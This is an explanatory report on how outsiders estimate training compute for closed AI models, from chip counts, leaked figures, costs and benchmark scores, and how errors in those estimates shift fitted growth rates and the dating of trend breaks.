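# How estimated training compute for closed AI models affects the dating of trend breaks

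## What is training compute, and why does it have to be estimated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. Researchers plot it against release dates and fit lines to estimate how fast it is growing and, sometimes, when growth sped up or slowed down. Developers of most leading models no longer publish the number, so outsiders estimate it, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, ten or more. Errors of that size can change both the estimated growth rate and the date at which growth appears to change.

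### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Many trend studies take their figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, and a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one. If a developer builds on a base model, the total includes the base model's training.

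A training compute figure normally covers only the run that produced the finished model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while GPT-4.5's training run probably cost a few hundred million. Most of the difference went to experiments. Some cases also have no settled convention, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

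The numbers span such a range that an ordinary chart is useless. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶. Drawn to scale, GPT-3 would stand at less than a thousandth of Grok 4's height. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples and one unit is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. Growth by a constant factor each year then becomes a straight line:

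log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (time in years)

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the growth rate is 10ᵇ. The doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

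The same arithmetic converts an estimation error into time. If compute grows 5x per year, an estimate that is three times too high puts a model about eight months ahead of its true position on the trend, and one that is ten times too high puts it seventeen months ahead.

### What closed models leave out

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others release closed models, keeping the weights private and letting customers use the model only through a product or a programming interface. Developers of closed models often withhold the training details as well.

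Readers can easily check a training compute figure when the developer publishes enough detail, as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B. Meta's paper gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, along with the model's size (405 billion parameters) and the amount of text it was trained on (15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Multiplying six by the parameter and token counts also gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

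No such check is possible for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers exam results and limitations at length, but states that it contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or the construction of the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding these details. Two charts in the report show compute on the horizontal axis, but in units where GPT-4 equals 1. According to the report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error rate on a body of code from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much compute that was.

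Developers that release a model's weights don't always disclose its training compute. Mistral AI lets researchers download Mistral Large 2, but the model's entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, describes the compute figure as a guess from sparse details. Across the whole database, Epoch AI's *Records* lists a training compute value for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%. Many of the models without a value are obscure and matter little to a trend, but missing values for the most capable models are a problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 were available only through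 a programming interface.

When a model's training compute is unpublished, analysts usually estimate it, because using only models with published figures would leave out much of what they want to measure. The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI never gave that number. Epoch AI worked it out from secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. *Compute-intensive models* grades the estimate "Speculative" and notes that it rests on much less information than most other entries. The 90% confidence interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a fivefold range.

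People who use these estimates tend to leave out the caveats recorded in the database. Stanford HAI plots GPT-4 like any other model in its chart of American and Chinese training compute. In a 2024 study of compute growth, Epoch AI used GPT-4 to check a trend. It projected forward from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x per year, which gave 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. The estimate for GPT-4, rounded to 2 × 10²⁵, fell between them. That is decent evidence for the trend if the estimate is right, but the 90% interval for GPT-4 is wider than the gap between the two projections.

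### The largest models and the best ones

Trend studies usually focus on frontier models. A frontier model here is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, as defined in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). A model keeps the label after larger ones overtake it, and the compute a new model needs to qualify keeps rising.

Other definitions of "frontier" are in use, some of them at Epoch AI itself. The "frontier" field in Epoch AI's *Records* covers only the top five models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, a group it expects to stay at around 14 to 16 models.

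The exact cutoff matters little. When Epoch AI varied it from the top five to the top twenty, growth from 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year. The type of definition matters more. An older Epoch AI rule selected models well above the average of a two-year window, and on the same data it gives 3.7x per year, against 5.3x for the top ten. For closed models, estimated compute also determines whether they are in the top ten at all, so an estimate that is too low can lower the trend line or remove the model from the sample.

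None of these definitions includes ability, and a model trained with more compute is not necessarily more capable. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it performed better on useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI says this is because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text.

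Comparisons between companies show the same thing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In the 2026 edition of the data, Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a score of 147 and an estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5 a score of 150 and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both compute figures are speculative. The scores' margins of error overlap, so they don't establish that GPT-5 is the better model, but it seems to be at least as capable with roughly an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, also scores about 150, with an estimated fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

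A trend through the best models can therefore look different from a trend through the largest. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Even a tripling over that period is growth of only about 1.6x per year, while the largest training runs were growing at 5x per year. A chart that switches from the largest models to the best partway through will show a slowdown that is in neither set.

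### What a trend break is

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold a year for three years and then fourfold a year for three more. On a logarithmic scale the points rise along a steep straight line, then along a shallower one, and the two lines meet at the end of year three. The change at that date is one kind of trend break, called a change of slope, or kink.

A break can also be a jump. If compute grows fourfold a year throughout, but every developer moves to clusters ten times bigger at the end of year three, the chart shows two parallel lines with a gap of one unit between them, because the growth rate is the same before and after the jump. The difference is important to forecasters because an unnoticed jump leaves the forecast wrong by a fixed factor, while the error from an unnoticed kink grows every year. Real data are scattered enough that jumps and kinks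 can be hard to tell apart, and some fitted models allow for both at once.

Some test is necessary before anyone announces a break, because a line that may bend always fits at least as well as one that may not. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. It starts from how badly a line misses the points and adds a charge for every extra quantity that the analyst had to fit, such as a second slope:

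BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is how probable the data are if the fitted line is right. The model with the lower score is preferred, so a break is included only if it improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters.

In the 2024 study, Epoch AI tested possible break dates, excluding any that left fewer than ten models on one side, and kept the date with the lowest BIC. For notable models in general, a broader group than frontier models, the straight line scored 1,351.9 and the kinked line 1,358.1, so BIC favored the straight line. For frontier models, with two outlying game-playing systems removed, the straight line scored 222.4, a kink in January 2018 scored 201.5, and a jump in August 2018 scored 203.2. These scores clearly favor a break but give almost no basis for choosing between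 the kink and the jump, whose dates are seven months apart.

Analysts can use BIC to choose a date for the break, but it doesn't measure how uncertain that date is. They estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which tests how much the date varies when the sample changes. They draw a random sample of the same size from the original models, so that some models repeat and others drop out, and then fit everything again. Epoch AI did this 1,000 times, and the interval for the frontier kink ran from October 2016 to August 2019, nearly three years.

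Even that spread leaves out error in the compute estimates. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the models to measure how much the result depends on which ones are included, but it treats each model's compute estimate as exact. If the estimate for GPT-4 is twice the true value, the same error appears in every sample that includes GPT-4.

### Why forecasters care about the date

Forecasters mostly extend a fitted line into the future, and they use the break date to decide where that line should begin. Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grew 5.3x per year from 2010 to May 2024, but 4.2x per year in the part of that period after the 2018 break. Over five years, the higher rate multiplies compute by about 4,200 and the lower one by about 1,300.

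Past data allow a rough test of extrapolation. Training compute for frontier models grew 6.9x per year from 2010 until just before GPT-3 came out in 2020. If it had kept growing at that rate from GPT-3 onward, the largest model in March 2023 would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the estimate for GPT-4. Most of the data behind the 6.9x figure came from before 2018, when growth was faster.

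Policy work depends on such projections because some AI regulations apply above a fixed amount of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* extrapolates database trends to predict that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a median of 81. The paper warns that the selection of models in the database may bias the result.

Breaks also appear in measures of ability. Epoch AI dates one to April 2024, after which its capabilities index rose 90% faster than in the two years before. That index is based on test scores, which outsiders can measure once a model is available, but they can't directly measure a closed model's training compute. The problem is worst for recent breaks, because only a handful of models come after the proposed date. Many of those have only estimated compute, and some of the newest have no figure.

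## How is compute inferred from chips, training time, costs and leaks?

Analysts can work out a model's training compute directly in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, or they can count the operations that the model's size and training data require. For closed models, some of these inputs are usually missing, so analysts fill the gaps with typical values from other training runs, with leaks, or with an executive's remark about what a model cost.

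### The two formulas

The hardware formula multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

The peak is the top speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A V100 has a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

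2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The chip-days came from OpenAI, but Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the 16-bit format. At 50% utilisation, the estimate for the same run would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

Counting operations avoids the hardware altogether:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When text passes forward through a model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding about four more. If developers train the model on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

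Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, but use only a few of them to process each token. The formula counts only active parameters, so it leaves out the experts not used for that token.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows enough about a model, because this avoids guessing the utilisation. Both methods can be tried on Apertus, an open Swiss model, because *Apertus* (2025) gives the details. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' own estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 7% higher.

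The hardware method is harder to apply, even with this much disclosure. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia Grace-Hopper modules, which have a peak of roughly 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At full speed they would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 32%. But the 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and other overheads. The developers think a realistic schedule that includes them is 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers utilisation to 21%. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed 40% utilisation, would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the developers' figure.

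The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. This is reasonable because developers have the logs of their own training runs. For Apertus, the outsider's guess would fall far outside that margin and put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

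### Utilisation and peak speed

Epoch AI says utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. When a developer doesn't report it, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of the same period. Its older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, suggests 30% for large language models. The guide also lists values reported for large multi-chip runs, from 25% for GPT-3 to as much as 62% for GSPMD, a system for spreading training across many chips. Google trained its LaMDA model with GSPMD at 56.5% utilisation.

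Utilization varies just as much in more recent runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on large clusters of Nvidia H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for pre-training on up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, with 31% in the best stretches. The EngGPT2 run used about 250,000 chip-hours and came to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. An estimate that assumed 40% utilization would have been about twice as high.

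Papers also differ in how they count utilisation. Researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reported 43% to 52% of peak on A100s in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), which probably helped make 50% look like a sensible guess two years later. But their percentages include repeated work, because their system saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.

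In the paper's example, 1,024 A100s, each running at 140 × 10¹² FLOP/s, could train a model of GPT-3's size on 300 billion tokens in 34 days. That is 4.2 × 10²³ operations, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ from multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens, because the chips repeat some of the work. Excluding the repeated work lowers utilisation from 45% to 34%. Most developers now report "model FLOP utilisation", which excludes repeated work. An analyst who applies the older percentage, which includes it, to a new run will overestimate its compute by about a third.

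A gradual change in utilisation would affect trends more than an error in one model's estimate. If utilisation has risen over the years and an analyst uses the same value for every model, the estimates will be too high for old models and too low for new ones, so the fitted growth rate will be too low. Epoch AI looked for such a rise in frontier models since 2018 and found weak evidence of one. It left the effect out of its main analysis because the data were poor and the impact was small.

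An estimate can also use the wrong peak speed, because a chip has several. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 can perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, reported that AI companies reached up to 35% utilisation with 8-bit numbers on very large models, and 40% with 16-bit. At those rates, an 8-bit run performs about 1.75 times as many operations per hour as a 16-bit run. The gap can be wider for older chips. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical model, trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

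Datasheets can also inflate the estimate, because they often quote a chip's peak speed for "sparse" calculations, in which it skips some of the numbers. Training normally uses dense calculations, which have half that peak speed. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gives the H100's speed as around 2,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s, whereas *Deep Ignorance* gives a dense 16-bit peak of 989 × 10¹². The larger number is fine for sparse or 8-bit work, but using it for an ordinary 16-bit training run would double the compute estimate.

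### GPT-4

The usual figures for GPT-4 come from an article in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they gathered their information from "many sources". The article was behind a paywall, but its details soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

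According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, Metaverse Imagen's reposted version of the text, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, for a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The text attributes part of the low utilisation to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model.

An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With the shorter duration and the lower utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

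25,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 312 × 10¹² × 0.32 = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With the longer duration and the higher utilisation, it gives:

25,000 × (100 × 86,400) × 312 × 10¹² × 0.36 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ corresponds to 95 days at 33%.

The leak also gives enough detail to estimate compute by counting operations. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and sends each token through two of the experts. It was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Two experts have 222 billion parameters, and multiplying that by 6 FLOP per parameter per token and by 13 trillion tokens gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some parameters outside the experts are also used for every token. If there are about 54 billion of those, the estimate rises to 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's total size is still about 1.8 trillion parameters.

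The two methods agree on GPT-4, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because all the inputs come from one article. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists agreement between the methods among the possible ways to verify a developer's declared compute. An inspector could compare two separate sources, such as a data center's logs and the model's design documents, and a false entry in one would conflict with the other.

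Some of the leaked numbers may have been calculated from the others. Somebody who knew GPT-4's size and token count could have used them to calculate a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then divided that by what 25,000 chips can do at full speed during the training run. This gives a utilisation of 32% for a 100-day run and 35% for a 90-day run, almost exactly the leaked range. The leaked cost of $63 million may also have been calculated. Spread over 54 to 60 million chip-hours, it comes to a little over a dollar an hour, which could easily be an assumed rental price. If the token count was wrong, the total and the utilisation would both be wrong but would still agree with each other.

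An earlier estimate shows how much the result depended on assumptions about utilisation and training time. In March 2023, four months before the leak, a commenter on an online forum calculated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The commenter took 25,000 A100s from an investment bank's note, rounded the peak to 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and assumed 90 days at 50% utilisation. At 34% utilisation, the middle of the leaked range, the same calculation gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 90 days was also a guess, based on when OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and when it finished GPT-4. Someone replied that the public dates left room for six months or more, which would have at least doubled the estimate.

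The forum post shows that a count of 25,000 chips was circulating before the SemiAnalysis article. This mildly supports the count, unless the bank and SemiAnalysis had the same sources. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the PyTorch software project, guessed in response to an earlier rumor about GPT-4's design that "info like this is passed around".

Later sources disagree on the chip count. Patel and Nishball, writing in the same newsletter a year after the leak, repeated the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 90 to 100 days, but with about 20,000 A100s. Those numbers are consistent only if utilisation was 40% to 44%. At the leaked 32% to 36%, 20,000 chips would have produced only 1.6 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Forum discussions have mentioned 10,000 chips, which would have needed about six months.

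Many later sources only repeat these numbers. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch AI's dataset to give 57 million A100-hours for GPT-4, which is exactly 25,000 chips running for 95 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also relies on Epoch AI's data and gives the original 90 to 100 days. A reader who saw these figures separately might think that GPT-4's training run was well documented.

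Another clue, at least partly separate from the leak, is a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2024. According to ZDNET, he said that a model with trillions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia is in a good position to know how customers use its chips, but Huang was giving round numbers for a type of model.

The other comes from Inflection, a rival developer, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that the better model used at least as much. If so, and if the 40% is right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. However, Inflection had no more official access to OpenAI's figures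 than anyone else, and may have taken its number for GPT-4 from the leak.

These clues all point to around 2 or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even so, Epoch AI's fivefold interval is a more believable estimate of the uncertainty than the leak's narrow range of 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵, because it allows for the chance that the leaked inputs are wrong.

### Turning a cost into compute

Sometimes the only clue is money. If an analyst knows what a training run cost and can guess the price of an hour on one chip, dividing the cost by the price gives the chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

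training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is the best-known case. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, wrote in a note added to an article on the model that Anthropic had told him it "cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Simon Willison quoted the note on his blog. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. For trend charts it uses a single figure, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

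The range is wide because the spending, chip price and utilisation are all uncertain. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Suppose "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, an H100 costs $2 an hour and utilisation is 40%. The money then buys 15 million chip-hours, and training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With $20 million, $3 an hour and 30% utilisation, the result is 7 × 10²⁴. With $50 million, $1.50 an hour and 50%, it is 5.9 × 10²⁵. It could be higher still if the model was trained with 8-bit numbers. Anthropic's statement that the model was below 10²⁶ FLOP is better evidence than the cost because it concerns compute directly, but it only sets an upper limit.

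A vague cost figure is even less useful for measuring growth from one model to the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Both descriptions would be true whether the newer model used twice as much compute as the older one or half as much.

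Epoch AI also estimated Mistral Large's training compute by combining a known training cost with the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider, and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 10% above the EU's threshold, so a slightly higher hourly price would put the estimate below it. Epoch AI then estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Mistral Large 2, using details of the first model, including this estimate, along with information about the training cluster and benchmark scores.

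The bigger difficulty is knowing what a stated cost includes. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. It estimates that the value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity, came to about $40 million. When experiments and other development work are included, its estimate of the hardware cost is about $90 million. The leaked figure was $63 million. An executive could honestly quote any of these as the cost of GPT-4, and the largest is 20 times the smallest.

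Even for the final run alone, the price per hour depends on who owns the chips. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice those based on the price of buying hardware. Large customers also negotiate, and some of the quotes the researchers requested from cloud providers were far below the listed prices. The researchers estimate that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. If Anthropic's "few tens of millions" covered all of that work, the final run may have accounted for less than half.

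Very few developers have published both the cost and the hardware hours of a training run, which are needed to properly test compute estimates based on cost. Cottier and colleagues found two, including Meta, whose OPT-175B took 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. Their method, applied to the known hardware hours, gave $1.5 million at cloud prices and $0.7 million at ownership prices. An analyst working backward from the true cost would have overestimated OPT-175B's compute by a factor of 1.3 with cloud prices, or 2.8 with ownership prices.

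The other was BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, which cost $3 million including experiments. The method gave $1.99 million for the final run at cloud prices and $0.8 million at ownership prices. Treating the whole $3 million as the cost of that run would have overstated its compute by a factor of 1.5 or nearly 4, respectively. All four errors are overestimates. Two models from 2022 can't establish a general bias, but they suggest that cost-based figures are more likely to be too high than too low, especially when the stated cost includes experiments.

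### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much each could plausibly change an estimate for a large closed model. The last column shows the highest value in the range divided by the lowest.

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 to $3 for an H100; renting costs about twice as much as owning | 2 to 4 |
| Chip count | 10,000 to 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 | 2.5 |
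| Number format | 8-bit or 16-bit on an H100 | 2 |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 with the leak, six months or more without it | 1.1 to 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% for most large runs | 1.7 |

Price is the largest source of uncertainty, but only when an analyst starts from a cost, and uncertainty about what that cost covers adds to it. Sources often combine the chip count and training time into a single number, chip-hours, which Cottier and colleagues treat as accurate to within a factor of three. Uncertainty about the number format was not much of a problem for GPT-4, because A100s have no 8-bit floating-point mode, but it is for models trained on H100s and later chips.

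Utilisation is the smallest of these problems, although it gets a lot of attention because every hardware estimate needs it. The hardware rarely allows much more than 50%, and a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a run has good reason to fix a problem that keeps utilisation at 15%. Estimates of the number of chips have no similar limits, and the possible error has grown with the size of clusters. Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s running for 100 days with 8-bit numbers could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, 28 times their figure for GPT-4. If a developer has one cluster of that size and several smaller ones, guessing wrong about which of them trained a model could cause a larger error than any in the table.

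## How is compute inferred from benchmark scores, and how far off can it be?

When a developer discloses nothing about a model's chips, training time or cost, outsiders can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an analyst can base the estimate on the compute used to train other models with the same score. Epoch AI used this method, called benchmark imputation, for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the leading closed models in the two years after GPT-4.

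### From a score to a compute estimate

The analyst first collects scores for models whose training compute is known. The benchmarks include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. In its simplest form the curve is:

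score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness. To estimate an undisclosed model's compute, the analyst solves for x:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Epoch AI estimates compute from each benchmark separately and takes the median, which limits the effect of a model being unusually good or bad at one kind of task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one involving images. An analyst with only the coding scores would overestimate the compute of a model like Sonnet 4.5.

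Epoch AI also recommends combining the benchmark estimate with any evidence about the developer's hardware, as it did for Google's Gemini Ultra. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said in the podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that a guess based on Google's chips and one based on benchmarks were "kind of similar", at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He said the figure could still be off by a factor of five.

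The precision of an estimate depends heavily on where the score falls on the curve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that, across 809 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times more compute adds 0.79 to ln(score / (1 − score)), so k is 0.79. With that value, raising a score from 50% to 51% increases the compute estimate by 12%, while raising it from 95% to 96% nearly doubles the estimate.

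A difference of a point or two in a benchmark score can easily come from how someone ran the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that scores depend on choices such as how much text a model may generate and how many attempts it gets. Epoch AI used reported scores, which don't all come from the same setup.

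### The Llama 3 cutoff

Better training methods and data also raise benchmark scores, so newer models often beat older ones that used the same compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) gives Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 as examples. If an analyst fits one curve to old and new models together, the old models pull the curve down, and the analyst overestimates how much compute a modern developer needs to reach a high score.

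Epoch AI tried to avoid this by restricting the reference set to models at least as compute-efficient as Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. It fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept only models that scored above that curve for their compute. It still thought the closed models were probably more efficient than Llama 3, which would make the compute estimates somewhat too high.

The cutoff leaves fewer models to fit, and compute described as "known" can itself be an estimate. Epoch AI's documentation lists Mistral Large as a model with known compute, but that figure was inferred from a cost.

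### How well it works on models with known compute

Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out a model whose compute was known, refitting the curves, and comparing the model's estimated compute with the true value. It also did this leaving out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
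| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That average apparently comes from only seven estimates of six models, since the seven errors in the table also average 2.2. Five of the seven estimates were too high.

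Leaving out the whole Llama 3 family is the most realistic test, because a developer that discloses nothing has no models in the reference set. The errors in this test would distort measurements of growth. The largest Llama used six times as much compute as the middle one, but the estimates differ by a factor of only 2.3. The method overestimated the gap between the smallest and middle models, giving a factor of 57 when the actual factor was nine.

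All six are open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. The average error would carry over to closed models if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google converted compute into scores about as efficiently as those three developers, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Mertens and colleagues compared models from ten major developers. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, they found that the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as the one at the 10th. If that spread is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, an estimate based on this one benchmark would be off by a factor of more than six for one model in five. Using several benchmarks and a stricter reference set should reduce the error, but nobody can measure by how much without knowing the closed models' compute.

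Some developers may also consistently get more performance from the same compute. The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report imply that OpenAI's models are about 2.2 times as compute-efficient as Meta's, so an estimate for an OpenAI model based on Meta's curve would be about 2.2 times too high. However, the margins of error are wide enough to include no difference. The calculation also relies on outside guesses about how much compute OpenAI used, which is the quantity being estimated.

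DeepSeek-V2 may be the best guide to what happens when a developer is unusually efficient. Imputation overestimated its compute by a factor of 4.6.

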